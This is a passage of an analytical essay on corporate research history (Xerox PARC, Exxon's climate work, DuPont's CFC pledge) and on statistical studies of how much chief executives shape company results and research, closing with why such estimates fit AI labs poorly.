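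Gary Starkweather developed the laser printer by using a laser to draw a page on the drum of a copier. He had started the work at a Xerox laboratory in New York State, but his manager thought nobody in Rochester would listen to Starkweather and sent him to PARC. In 1972 a government laboratory asked for bids to supply five laser printers, and a Xerox executive refused to bid because the company might lose $150,000 on repairs. Two years later a product committee was about to choose a different technology, but it changed its mind after Goldman took its planning and marketing vice-presidents to California overnight to watch the laser printer work. Xerox brought out a high-speed version in 1977, and IEEE Spectrum estimated that its profits repaid, with interest, everything the company had spent on PARC in the first ten years.

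Goldman's flight suggests that Xerox could easily have decided against the printer, but the printer suited its existing business well. It was in effect a copier that took its pages from a computer. Large organisations already leased Xerox machines, Xerox technicians already repaired them, and the company earned more from a fast printer the more pages it produced.

A personal computer fitted none of this, but Xerox tried to sell one in the same way. The Star, its commercial successor to the Alto, appeared in 1981 at $16,995. A system for three people, with a network and a shared printer, cost over $100,000 and could not use other companies' software or equipment. The sales force offered it mainly to the largest corporations. IBM released its much simpler PC that August. Xerox's leaders also had less reason to hurry than it seems in hindsight. *Xerox xooms toward the office of the future*,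 a magazine article of the period reproduced by GUIdebook, estimated that office products brought in about $300 million of the company's $8.2 billion in revenue.

### Did Xerox waste PARC?

Xerox made use of at least one PARC invention, the laser printer, which contradicts the popular story that ignorant executives threw away all of the laboratory's work. To test the rest of that story, Henry Chesbrough traced 35 companies that took technology out of Xerox's laboratories from 1979 onwards. In *Graceful exits and missed opportunities* (2002), he found that Xerox kept the projects that fitted its strategy and let the others go, and so gave up much of what those others might have earned. Some of the companies raised venture capital and prospered.

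But the companies that prospered seldom did so with their original plans. Chesbrough and Richard Rosenbloom, who had also set up the study of RCA's disc, looked closely at six of them. One was Adobe, whose founders, John Warnock and Charles Geschke, had spent more than a year urging Xerox to let other companies use its software for describing printed pages. The head of the printing division could not see how Xerox would make money by giving it away. Warnock and Geschke left and at first planned to sell complete publishing systems, much as Xerox would have done. They changed their minds after Steve Jobs of Apple told them he wanted only the software. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom think the manager was at least partly right, since Xerox might never have profited from an open standard.

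Robert Metcalfe, one of Ethernet's inventors, left PARC in 1979 to found 3Com and licensed Xerox's patents for $1,000. Xerox had a reason to accept a price that now looks very low. It wanted DEC's help in connecting its printers to DEC computers, and a widely used network would help with that. 3Com later prospered by selling network cards for IBM PCs through independent dealers, a market that did not exist when Metcalfe left. In June 2000 its shares were worth about 30% more than Xerox's, although that was close to the peak of a boom in technology stocks.

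Metaphor, by contrast, kept Xerox's approach. It sold its own software on its own hardware through its own sales force, and in 1991 IBM bought it for less than its investors had put in. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom chose their six cases to illustrate an argument, so they cannot be used to estimate how often changing plans rescued a company. Chesbrough's *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies* covered all 35 spin-offs. Companies with more venture investors on their boards did better financially, and those with a Xerox insider as chief executive did worse. That fits the idea that people trained at Xerox looked for opportunities too close to copiers, but it could also mean that venture investors had picked the most promising companies.

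Xerox's executives let valuable inventions go, but in most of these cases nobody, including the inventors, yet knew how to make money from them. The executives can fairly be blamed for how little they searched for a way to do so. Wilson had invented a new way of charging for a machine that experts thought unsellable, and his successors treated his solution as the normal way to sell technology.

### The retreat from corporate science

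RCA and Xerox were early examples of disappointment with central laboratories, and many companies later cut back on them. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi counted about 452,000 scientific articles published between 1980 and 2006 by employees of more than 4,000 American companies. Among companies that published at all, the average number of articles a year fell by about 60%, while the average number of patents doubled. Some of the fall came from new companies that did little science. But companies that had been publishing in the early 1980s also cut their output by about a quarter per decade, and the drop was concentrated in leading journals and highly cited papers.

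Arora and colleagues doubt that companies published less mainly because they left more of their research unpublished, partly because government surveys also show research shrinking from 28% of corporate research and development in 1985 to 21% in 2009. They also found from share prices that investors came to value companies' existing expertise less, while the value of patents held steady. If research had simply become more expensive, investors should have valued that expertise more, because it would cost more to replace. Inventors still drew on science as much as before, so companies seem to have found it less profitable to produce the science themselves.

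Several changes could have caused this. Universities and start-ups were offering more inventions for sale, and companies had narrowed their range of products, which left them fewer uses for an unexpected discovery. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), an earlier version of the study, linked the decline to this narrowing and to globalisation. Pressure for quick profits may also have contributed.

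Corporate publications fell across many industries, and in Europe as well between 1997 and 2007. Thousands of chief executives are unlikely to have lost faith in science independently, so a historian who blames one of them for shrinking a laboratory in the 1990s first has to show that it shrank more than competitors' laboratories did. Shared beliefs may still have played a part. Arora and colleagues suggest that managers had become more aware of how hard it is to manage research in a large company, and stories like those of RCA and Xerox would have encouraged that view.

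Individual companies also had some choice over when to retreat. IBM's scientists published 594 articles in 1981, 1,212 in 1992 and 602 in 2006. In 1989, while the number was still rising, IBM's managers changed how they rewarded scientists, requiring them to earn between a quarter and a half of their points through patents.

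## Exxon and DuPont, 1974–1995: what companies did when their scientists found a danger

Corporate laboratories sometimes study whether their company's existing products cause harm. In the late 1970s, scientists at Exxon warned its leaders that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet. Exxon paid for ambitious climate research, cut it a few years later, and then spent decades telling the public the science was uncertain. DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which it sold as Freon, promised in the 1970s to stop making them if research showed they were dangerous. In March 1988 it refused to stop, then changed its mind within three weeks.

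### Exxon's carbon dioxide research

In July 1977 James Black, a senior Exxon scientist, told the company's Management Committee that people were most likely changing the climate by burning fossil fuels. Inside Climate News' *Exxon’s Own Research Confirmed Fossil Fuels’ Role in Global Warming Decades Ago* describes a second talk, in 1978, in which Black reported outside estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 2 to 3°C on average and the poles by as much as 10°C. Black wrote that hard decisions about energy might become critical in five to ten years.

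Exxon was unusually open to such research at the time. It was considering becoming a diversified energy company, and in 1977 its chairman, Clifton Garvin, hired Edward David, a former research director of Bell Labs, to run Exxon Research and Engineering. But the push for a carbon dioxide programme came largely from Henry Shaw, a scientist whose job was to find projects of national importance that might win federal money. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Believed Deep Dive Into Climate Research Would Protect Its Business*, Shaw told David in 1978 that Exxon needed a team with a good enough reputation to "carry bad news, if any, to the corporation". A year later he gave a more defensive reason, that legislation affecting the business would probably pass. Shaw's assistant, Garvey, recalled in *Written Statement to the Congressional Oversight Committee* (2019) that Exxon wanted a "place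 at the table" when scientists and officials discussed how to respond.

Shaw's main project was to study how fast the oceans absorbed carbon dioxide. Nobody knew the rate, and the faster it was, the longer the world could go on burning oil. In August 1979 Exxon installed instruments on a supertanker, the *Esso Atlantic*, to measure carbon dioxide in the air and surface water between the Gulf of Mexico and the Persian Gulf. The company lacked expertise in ocean chemistry, so it recruited Wallace Broecker and Taro Takahashi of Columbia University, who insisted on publishing the results whatever they were. At its peak the programme cost more than $900,000 a year.

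Shaw and Garvey also proposed testing 100 bottles of vintage French wine, but Exxon never carried out the study. Grapes take their carbon from the air, and fossil fuels contain almost no carbon-14, so old vintages could have shown how much of the extra carbon dioxide came from fuel and how much from cleared forests.

In 1980 Exxon began hiring scientists to build climate models. Two years later Roger Cohen, who led its theoretical research, reported that the company's analysis agreed with the scientific consensus that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. He warned that the findings might attract press attention but thought Exxon had an "ethical responsibility" to let its scientists publish them. They published at least three papers in 1983 and 1984.

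### How good the projections were

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared this work with the temperatures that followed. It found 16 projections in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, mostly with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

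Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if it differed from the observed warming by no more than the statistical uncertainty. Ten of the 16 projections passed this test, and 12 passed when it allowed for differences between the carbon dioxide levels the scientists had assumed and the real ones. Because several projections were high and low versions of the same forecast, Supran and colleagues also counted each graph or table once, and ten of 12 then passed the test without the carbon dioxide adjustment. Their headline range of 63% to 83% comes from these counts.

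On average the projections showed 0.20°C of warming per decade, with an uncertainty of 0.04°C, compared with 0.19°C for 18 academic and government models. Supran and colleagues also calculated skill scores, which compare a projection's errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no better than the no-warming forecast scores zero. The projections averaged 67%. Those from Exxon's own models averaged 72% or 75%, depending on the test, and the academic and government models averaged 69%.

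An executive in 1982 could not have known which projections would prove right, so their accuracy is little help in judging what Exxon's leaders should have believed. The comparison with outside models is more useful because it shows that Exxon's scientists knew about as much as anyone. They were also about as uncertain as their academic colleagues, and never suggested that people might not be warming the planet.

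Some research on Exxon has links to the company's opponents. Supran and Oreskes have advised on some lawsuits against oil companies. According to Matthews and Eaton (2023), in *Inside Exxon's Strategy to Downplay Climate Change*, the Rockefeller Family Fund, which gives grants for litigation against Exxon, paid for part of Supran and Oreskes's study. Fund officials wrote in The New York Review of Books that it had also given grants to Inside Climate News. But the central documents are Exxon's own, and the company has posted some of them online, including its *Technological Forecast on CO2 Greenhouse Effect* (1980), which projected that carbon dioxide would double by about 2060.

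Exxon has responded to criticism by defending its scientists. In 2015 a spokesman told Inside Climate News that their opinions had always been "solidly within the mainstream of the consensus scientific opinion of the day". Supran and colleagues' figures support this, but they criticize executives such as Lee Raymond, who as chief executive wrote in 2000 that science could not confirm "that fossil fuel use has led to any significant global warming". In 2023, when Matthews and Eaton asked about later internal documents, Darren Woods, the current chief executive, said that they looked bad out of context but that his former colleagues were "people of good intent".

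### Oil prices, laws and new managers

Exxon began to lose interest in the research while Garvin and David were still in charge. In early 1981 an internal review, *Atmospheric CO2 Scoping Study* (Long, 1981), advised against a larger programme because skilled modellers were scarce, the government was unlikely to pay, and there was "no near term threat of legislation to control CO2". Inside Climate News traces the later cuts to this review, although the review recommended continuing the existing projects.

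In June 1982, Exxon cut its climate research budget for that year from $900,000 to $385,000 and its 1983 budget to $150,000, according to a memo quoted in Inside Climate News' *Exxon Made Deep Cuts in Climate Research Budget in the 1980s*. Exxon ended the tanker project so abruptly that Garvey's team had not finished processing its data.

Garvey remembers the oil market collapsing at about this time and Exxon laying off staff across the company. Falling revenue explains why managers were looking for savings, but not why they cut this budget by five sixths. The original $900,000 was about 0.15% of the more than $600 million Exxon was spending each year on research and development. According to the memo, $150,000 would be enough to follow other people's discoveries and answer inquiries. Shaw had wanted expertise and a reputation that would help Exxon influence new laws, and these were worth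 less to the company if no laws were coming.

David's beliefs do not seem to have changed along with the budget. In October 1982 he told a conference that few people doubted that the world had begun to move away from fossil fuels. Exxon continued its modelling, and in 1985 it planned to spend up to $250,000 a year on carbon dioxide research. But its scientists published no peer-reviewed work on the subject from 1986 to 1990.

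Executives had more influence on what Exxon did next. In June 1988 James Hansen, a NASA scientist, told the Senate that global warming had begun. An internal Exxon memo that year included a proposal to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. A few months after the testimony Frank Sprow, the head of corporate research, wrote that any further greenhouse research should protect the value of Exxon's oil, gas and coal and preserve its business options. Sprow told Matthews and Eaton that Exxon adopted this as policy. The company stopped most of its internal climate research and paid universities and other organisations to do such work instead. It also helped found the Global Climate Coalition, which opposed limits on emissions.

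Los Angeles Times' *How Exxon went from leader* attributes Exxon's publicity campaign to fear that growing public agreement about climate change would lead to expensive policies. Cheap oil cannot explain why a company would pay for such a campaign. A reporter interviewed by WNYC Studios suspected that new managers also mattered, among them Raymond, who thought Exxon should stick to oil, but the reporter had no documents from 1986 to 1989 to confirm this. The political threat grew at about the same time as the management changed, so comparing Exxon before and after the change cannot separate their effects. Exxon's public doubt outlasted Raymond in a milder form. His successor, Rex Tillerson, publicly acknowledged the risks of climate change but privately called the worst-case scenario of the United Nations' climate panel "not credible".

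It is also hard to tell how much of the doubt was sincere. Sprow says that he and Raymond accepted that the climate was changing but questioned how much people were causing it. Cohen and David, whose laboratory had confirmed the consensus, later sided with Raymond. But the Los Angeles Times' *What Exxon knew about the Earth's melting Arctic* (2015) reported that in 1990 Exxon's board told a shareholder that the effects of warming were "very unclear" while the company's engineers in the Canadian Arctic were using warming projections in their plans. Planning around a forecast is better evidence of belief than a letter to a shareholder, but the engineers' plans don't show what the directors believed. Econlib's *Exxon and Climate Change* similarly objects to the case against Exxon, arguing that reporters had found "different employees with different beliefs at different times".

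### DuPont's pledge

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that these gases rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer would let more harmful ultraviolet light reach the ground.

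DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company asked Congress to wait two or three years while academic scientists funded by the chemical industry tested the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. In return, DuPont pledged to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment".

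Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became DuPont's chairman in 1974, believed that companies should help governments write environmental laws instead of fighting them. He had a senior executive help draft the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. But DuPont still resisted limits on CFCs, arguing that the limits would be costly and premature. Consumers and regulators acted before DuPont did. Johnson Wax stopped using CFCs in its aerosol sprays in 1975, other brands followed, and the federal government banned most of the remaining aerosol uses. European governments imposed no such ban, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

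The evidence then seemed to favour DuPont for a while. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of how much of the ozone layer CFCs would destroy from about 16% to between 2% and 4%. Measurements from the 1970s showed no loss. DuPont's own analysis found a change of +1.0%, with an uncertainty of 1.2%, according to an industry assessment published by UNEP, the United Nations' environment programme. DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes. Richard Heckert, a later chairman, said the substitutes cost more than CFCs, so they could never have competed.

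In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that the expected growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tried. DuPont's managers accepted their conclusion, and in September 1986 the company announced its support for international limits, though it still saw "no immediate danger" at current emission levels (DuPont 1986). A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by about 2000.

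In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Heckert refused on 4 March. In a letter quoted in *Du Pont*, a critical case study, he wrote that the company stood by its 1975 commitment but that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists that included McFarland, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Steed and McFarland recommended ending nearly all production. Senior managers agreed in less than a week, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs altogether.

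### Evidence, regulation or profit

Heckert said that DuPont acted as soon as it had hard evidence, and another executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. The timing partly supports them. Heckert was chairman for both decisions, so a change of leader cannot explain the reversal. The Montreal Protocol was already six months old and the market for substitutes had hardly changed since 4 March, but the panel's findings were new. However, Heckert had still refused after aircraft measurements linked chlorine to the Antarctic hole in late 1987. The panel reported losses over the Northern Hemisphere, where most people live, sooner than the standard models had predicted. DuPont also moved early by some scientists' standards. C&EN (1988), a chemistry magazine, reported only in late May that researchers who had attributed the Antarctic hole to natural air movements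 had conceded.

But new evidence also made stricter laws more likely, and Maxwell and Briscoe found that DuPont's officials knew this. In their view, the March announcement accelerated a decision the company had made in 1986, when its managers were clearly thinking about regulation. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were saying that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and the industry's chief lobbyist thought strict American rules were inevitable unless companies acted. A White House memo (Bledsoe 1987, in *Stratospheric Ozone Status*) confirms that officials were considering domestic controls "in lieu of or in addition to an international agreement". After the aerosol ban, DuPont had good reason to prefer a treaty that also bound its European rivals.

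Regulation could also make DuPont money. Its main CFCs had become cheap commodities that earned little profit. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and it expected few other companies to be able to make them. Customers would not pay those prices unless governments restricted CFCs, which is probably why DuPont dropped its research on substitutes when regulation seemed unlikely and resumed it when regulation seemed likely. But the profits were far from certain. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, Congress taxed the windfall from scarcer CFCs, and the law soon restricted some of the substitutes.

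European producers can be roughly compared with DuPont because they had access to the same research in 1986 and 1987. They still had their aerosol business and faced less pressure at home, and they accepted only limits that allowed production to grow. Scientific evidence alone therefore did not determine what companies did. Regulation and the prospect of selling substitutes best explain why DuPont turned against CFCs in 1986, and the panel's report best explains why it announced a complete phase-out in March 1988 rather than a year or two later.

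### Promises to act on future evidence

A pledge like DuPont's, to act on future evidence, lets a company keep selling a suspect product while accepting in principle that it might have to stop. The pledge required little of DuPont in 1975 and supported its request for delay. DuPont did not specify how large a threat had to be to count as "significant", who would judge whether research was "credible", or whether a prediction would be enough evidence. By 1977 the National Research Council had concluded that continued releases would cause "an appreciable reduction" in ozone, according to Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, but DuPont could reply that nobody had yet measured one. The wording was loose enough for Heckert to cite the pledge while refusing to stop, and for the company to present its reversal three weeks later as keeping its word.

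The Montreal Protocol left less to DuPont's judgment because it set amounts and dates, and governments could tighten them as evidence accumulated. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and the United States later moved its own deadline up to the end of 1995. DuPont's view of what was feasible also changed. In January 1990 it testified that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. In 1991, with substitutes on the way, its executives urged the EPA to speed up the timetable. A company that decides when its own promise applies can change its mind in either direction, which is a reason to ask who interprets AI companies' written safety thresholds.

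It also matters who can end the research. Exxon commissioned the tanker project and could stop it with a memo. Broecker and Takahashi had secured the right to publish, and Takahashi used the tanker data in papers in 1990 and 2009, but they could not keep the project going. DuPont could abandon its work on substitutes just as easily, but it could not stop the Ozone Trends Panel. One of DuPont's scientists was a member of the panel, which would have made the results harder for its managers to dismiss.

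Exxon had made no pledge like DuPont's. Shaw's team could report bad news to the corporation, but nobody had said how it would respond. A pledge might not have changed much, since DuPont could expect to sell a replacement for Freon, while Exxon had nothing comparable to replace oil. Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that climate policy would be harder because its costs would fall heavily on a few industries while its benefits would be spread widely.

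## Measuring how much chief executives matter, 1972–2026

The histories of DuPont, Xerox and Exxon are too few to show how much leaders usually matter, so management scholars have tried to measure this across hundreds or thousands of companies at once. They estimate the CEO effect, the share of the differences in companies' results or choices that they attribute statistically to who was chief executive. *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014) lists eleven estimates of the effect on American companies' profits, ranging from 8.7% to 31.6%, with most between 10% and 20%. Scholars still disagree about how much of the measured effect is luck.

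Lieberson and O'Connor published the first influential estimate in 1972. They followed 167 large American companies in 13 industries from 1946 to 1965. Industry accounted for 28.5% of the variation in profitability, the company for 22.6%, and its leader for 14.5%. Leaders mattered more in some industries, such as soaps and toiletries, than in others, such as shipbuilding.

Many scholars cited the study as evidence that circumstances leave leaders with little influence. Thomas (1988) argued that it showed the opposite, and supported this with a study of large British retailers. Both readings fit the figures, since the leader's share was half the industry's but far from zero. The figures were also rough, because few companies used the title of chief executive at the time, so Lieberson and O'Connor counted a change of leader whenever a company had a new president or chairman.

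Their study did not explain why leaders' results differed. Hambrick and Mason's 1984 upper echelons theory attributed such differences to executives' experience and values. According to Bekos and Chari, managers who rose through production or accounting tend to emphasise efficiency, while those from marketing or research favour innovation. The theory also holds that the characteristics of the whole top team predict a company's choices better than those of its chief executive alone. In *The relative importance of CEOs and non-CEOs over firm performance* (2019), Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle found that other top managers affected performance, though less than chief executives did.

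### How the statistics divide the credit

Variance measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. Researchers usually take each company's yearly return on assets (its profit divided by its assets) and calculate how much of the variance they can predict from the year, the industry, the company and the chief executive. Including the year accounts for booms and recessions. The CEO effect is the share of the variance that the chief executive's identity predicts beyond the other three factors. It measures how distinctive leaders are, not how good they are, so a leader who ruins a company adds to it as much as one who rescues it.

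The order in which factors enter the calculation greatly changes the estimated CEO effect, because the usual method attributes any shared effect to whichever factor comes first. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, obtained a CEO effect of 18.0% when they entered chief executives last and 52.8% when they entered them first. Researchers normally enter them last because the industry and company predate the leader. But that order credits the company with whatever earlier leaders built. For example, David Sarnoff gave RCA its habit of looking for the next television, yet the habit would count as a feature of RCA.

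Hambrick and Quigley noticed that the usual method rated Louis Gerstner, widely credited with saving IBM, as a poor chief executive. That method compares each leader with the company's average over the whole period, including the leader's own years and those of any successors. Hambrick and Quigley instead compared leaders with the condition of the company they inherited and with their industry's results at the time. *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* (Wernicke, Sajko and Boone, 2022) illustrates the difference with three successive leaders who score 5, 10 and 12. The average is 9, so the usual method credits the second leader with 1 point, while a comparison with the predecessor gives 5.

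The new method raised Hambrick and Quigley's estimate of the chief executive's share from 16.3% to 38.5% on the same data, while the company's share fell from 29.8% to 12.1%. Part of that shift may be a mistake, because the method can count a company's lasting strengths as the leader's effect when a couple of years of earlier results don't capture them.

### How much of the effect is luck

Even leaders who do nothing will appear to have an effect. Suppose a company has four chief executives over 20 years and its profit each year is a random number. The four leaders' average profits will still differ, because averages of a few random numbers rarely come out equal. Around the overall average, 20 yearly results can vary in 19 independent ways, and the averages of four leaders can vary in three. Chance spreads the variation evenly over all 19 in the long run, so the expected CEO share is:

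(4 − 1) / (20 − 1) = 3/19, or about 16%

That is the average over many such companies. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution, about one company in twenty would show a CEO share of 38% or more. Shorter tenures raise the average. With ten leaders in 20 years, it would be 9/19, or 47%, even if the leaders had no effect.

*The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (Fitza, 2014) showed that this problem affects real studies. Fitza found a CEO effect of 17.7% using actual profits from 1,425 companies. Fitza then replaced the profits with random numbers, kept the list of companies and leaders, and repeated the calculation 100 times. The average CEO effect was 13.3%. Subtracting the effect of chance left between 3.9% and 5.0% that was clearly due to chief executives.

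Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise without leaders who had served only one year and found a CEO effect of 11.0% in random numbers. The arithmetic from the one-company example gives the same figure. Their sample had 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies, so averaging by leader added 2,228 averages to the 1,399 company averages. That is 11% of the sample's 20,347 degrees of freedom, which is one fewer than its 20,348 yearly results.

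Quigley and Graffin argued, however, that Fitza had subtracted too much, because chance causes all of the variation in random data but only part of the variation in real profits. A standard correction, adjusted R-squared, penalises a model for each extra predictor. In the one-company example, it reduces the expected 16% to zero. In Quigley and Graffin's sample, it reduced the CEO effect from 18.0% to 13.0% for real profits and from 11.0% to zero for random numbers. They also used multilevel modelling, which estimates how widely leaders' effects vary instead of taking each leader's average at face value. This gave a CEO effect of 21.8% for real profits and 0.1% for random numbers.

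Quigley and Graffin's reply rules out the statistical artefact, but not luck that lasts for years. In *How much do CEOs really matter?*, Fitza (2017) answered that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method is used. The first test used random numbers that were independent from year to year, but luck can last for most of a leader's tenure. Quigley and Graffin themselves mention leaders who benefit from a product developed under their predecessor, and Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches at General Motors.

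They concede that their method cannot detect such luck, but expect it to cancel out because it can hide a leader's effect as easily as exaggerate it. It does not cancel out in a variance, which depends on squares. Suppose a leader truly adds 2 points to profits, and luck adds or subtracts 1 point with equal probability. The leader will seem to add either 3 points or 1. The squares of these, 9 and 1, average 5, while the square of the true effect is 4. Lasting luck therefore inflates the estimated CEO effect even when good and bad luck are equally common. The amount of inflation depends on how often luck lasts a whole tenure, which is hard to observe.

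The same doubt applies to evidence that chief executives have become more important. *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015) covers 1,015 American companies and 2,732 chief executives. The CEO effect on return on assets rose from 7.8% in 1950–1969 to 10.8% in 1970–1989 and 15.7% in 1990–2009, while industry's share fell from 16.1% to 3.5%. Quigley and Hambrick suggest that Americans came to see chief executives as more important partly because chief executives had become more important.

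But the unexplained share also doubled, from 22.9% to 46.7%, so leaders' averages could include more noise. That noise cannot explain the whole rise, because the multilevel estimate, which removes most of the noise, also rose, from 13.8% to 22.9%. Longer-lasting luck could still explain some of the rise.

### Deaths and illnesses

A leader's death or sudden illness gives a cleaner comparison than an ordinary succession because the board did not choose the timing. Researchers call these events natural experiments. In *Natural Experiments in Leadership Research*, Santoni and Sieweke reviewed 87 studies that use natural experiments of various kinds. In one of the best-known studies, published in 2005, Jones and Olken examined national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Economic growth in their countries changed afterwards, most strongly in autocracies, where leaders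 face fewer constraints.

Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) used Danish hospital records to study chief executives. They found that a chief executive's time in hospital affected the company's profitability and investment, and that the absence of other senior executives had no similar effect. The effects were larger in growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled people.

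These studies provide strong evidence that leaders have some influence, but less evidence about the effect of their beliefs. A hospital stay shows what happens when a company loses its leader's attention for a while, but not what it would have done under someone with different convictions. A death comes closer to that comparison because a new leader takes over, but it also disrupts the organisation, and the successor may have worked under the dead leader for years and share most of their views.

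### From profits to research

Profit is a poor measure of how much a leader's worldview influences a laboratory, because a leader can impose a conviction without making or losing much money. Leaders control research spending more directly. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How CEO Characteristics Affect R&D Spending* describes a study of 172 companies by Barker and Mueller (2002). They compared each company's research spending per employee with its industry's average and found that the chief executive's characteristics predicted between 11% and 14% of the variance.

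Spending was most strongly linked to the leader's age, with younger leaders spending more. Spending was also higher under leaders who owned more of the company's shares, had advanced degrees in science or engineering, or had worked in marketing or technical jobs.

Links between chief executives' characteristics and research spending do not prove that the executives caused the spending, because a board that already wants more research may hire an engineer to run the company. Barker and Mueller found that these characteristics predicted spending better the longer chief executives had been in office. If boards had only matched leaders to existing plans, the characteristics should have predicted spending just as well from the start. However, leaders who suit a company may last longer there, which could produce the same pattern.

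Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed top managers who moved between companies, whereas change-of-leader comparisons follow one company under different managers. They found that managers had recognisable styles, which explained a significant part of the differences in companies' investment, financial and organisational practices. If returns were unusually high or low under a chief executive at one company, they tended to be so at the next.

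The method depends on people who have run two large companies, and few have. A later study by Mackey found 51 companies whose chief executives had led more than one company, and estimated a CEO effect of 29.2% for them. Mackey concluded that both these executives and the companies that hired them were somewhat distinctive.

Galasso and Simcoe (2011) came closer to measuring a belief by inferring chief executives' expectations about their companies' future from their behaviour. They identified some as overconfident. Kluppel, Anand and Gbedjemaiho, in *Do Outside CEOs Change Firm Strategy More (or Less) Than Inside CEOs?*, report that overconfident leaders' companies had more patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They take this to mean that such leaders are more likely to change the direction of research. But the count shows only that research produced more, or more useful,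 inventions, which could happen without the company starting work on anything new.

Kluppel and colleagues' own study does measure direction. They sorted the patents of 580 American companies from 1992 to 2017 into 638 technical classes and calculated how far each company's mix shifted each year. A company that went from three patents in each of two classes to six in each would show no shift. A move into a closely related class counted less than a move into a distant one.

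Chief executives hired from outside redirected research less than insiders did, at least in their first years, although Kluppel and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that outsiders lacked detailed knowledge of the company's research and the power to change it. If so, a new leader with strong beliefs may need time, or allies in the laboratory, to change the research agenda. Patents are also a delayed and partial record of what a laboratory works on, so some early decisions may not appear in them until later.

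### Social responsibility

Corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary policies that benefit people other than a company's owners, is closer to risk priorities. Wernicke and colleagues applied Hambrick and Quigley's method to two databases of corporate social responsibility ratings and attributed about 30% of the variance to chief executives. The estimate was similar for policies on the environment, employees, products, human rights, diversity and the community. They also found the effect when leaders changed for reasons outside the company's control, which makes it less likely that the effect came from boards with new priorities choosing new leaders.

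The researchers chose social responsibility partly because they consider it a deliberate decision unaffected by chance. That claim is too strong, since ratings also depend on how agencies collect and judge information. The 30% figure also does not show that leaders influence social policy more than profit, because the same method gave 38.5% for return on assets, though in a different sample.

The CEO effect was larger for responsible activities than for irresponsible ones, which suggests that leaders differ more in the good works they start than in the harm they allow. A company's spending on safety research may therefore be better evidence of its leader's convictions than its accident record is, although the study did not test this.

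### Powerful chief executives and their boards

If leaders' beliefs affect research, giving a leader more power should strengthen that effect, but it won't necessarily lead to more research. *CEO Power and R&D Investment* (Naaman and Sun, 2021) examined 28,825 yearly records of large American public companies from 1994 to 2017. It measured power as the chief executive's share of the top five executives' total pay, a share that averaged about 40%. When the share was one standard deviation (about 12 percentage points) higher, research spending relative to the company's assets was 9% lower. Spending was also lower at companies where the chief executive chaired the board.

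Naaman and Sun's explanation is that shareholders can spread their money across many companies, while chief executives depend on one and so avoid risky projects. A powerful chief executive can avoid such projects more easily.

There are three reasons to treat the result cautiously. More than half of the records showed no research spending, so this was not a study of laboratories. The pay measure also depends on what the other four executives earn, so a company that pays its head of research generously will seem to have a weaker chief executive, however much authority the chief executive has. Finally, one of the control variables is partly calculated from research spending, which makes the estimate hard to interpret.

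The claim about boards is weaker still. Naaman and Sun report that the link between power and lower spending comes mainly from companies with weak governance, as measured by an index of how much a company's rules entrench its managers. But they define the group with the stronger link as companies that score below the median on this index, which means better governance. Either the definition contains an error or the conclusion is reversed.

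Other studies they cite show no simple relationship between oversight and research spending. One found that companies with larger boards spent less on research, and another found the same for family-owned companies. Employee share ownership was associated with higher spending in Taiwan's information technology industry. A 1991 study by Dechow and Sloan found that chief executives spent less on research in their last years in office, when they had little time left to benefit from it.

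Power may instead magnify what a leader already wants to do. Kang (2021), in *Management by Originals*, compared chief executives who held at least one patent with those who held none. Companies run by inventors changed strategy more, especially if the leader was powerful or the company had spare resources. Kang found no support for the prediction that inventor-led companies' strategies would differ more from those of other companies. An average like Naaman and Sun's combines leaders who want more research with leaders who want less, so it cannot predict what a particular powerful leader will do.

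### Why the estimates do not transfer to AI labs

Most of these calculations would leave out a laboratory whose founder still runs it. Fitza removed companies that had only one chief executive during the period, as did Quigley and Graffin, because the statistics cannot separate such a leader's effect from the company's. DeepMind would have been excluded on these grounds until August 2026. The two are also hard to separate conceptually, because much of what later looks like the company's character may have begun as its founder's beliefs.

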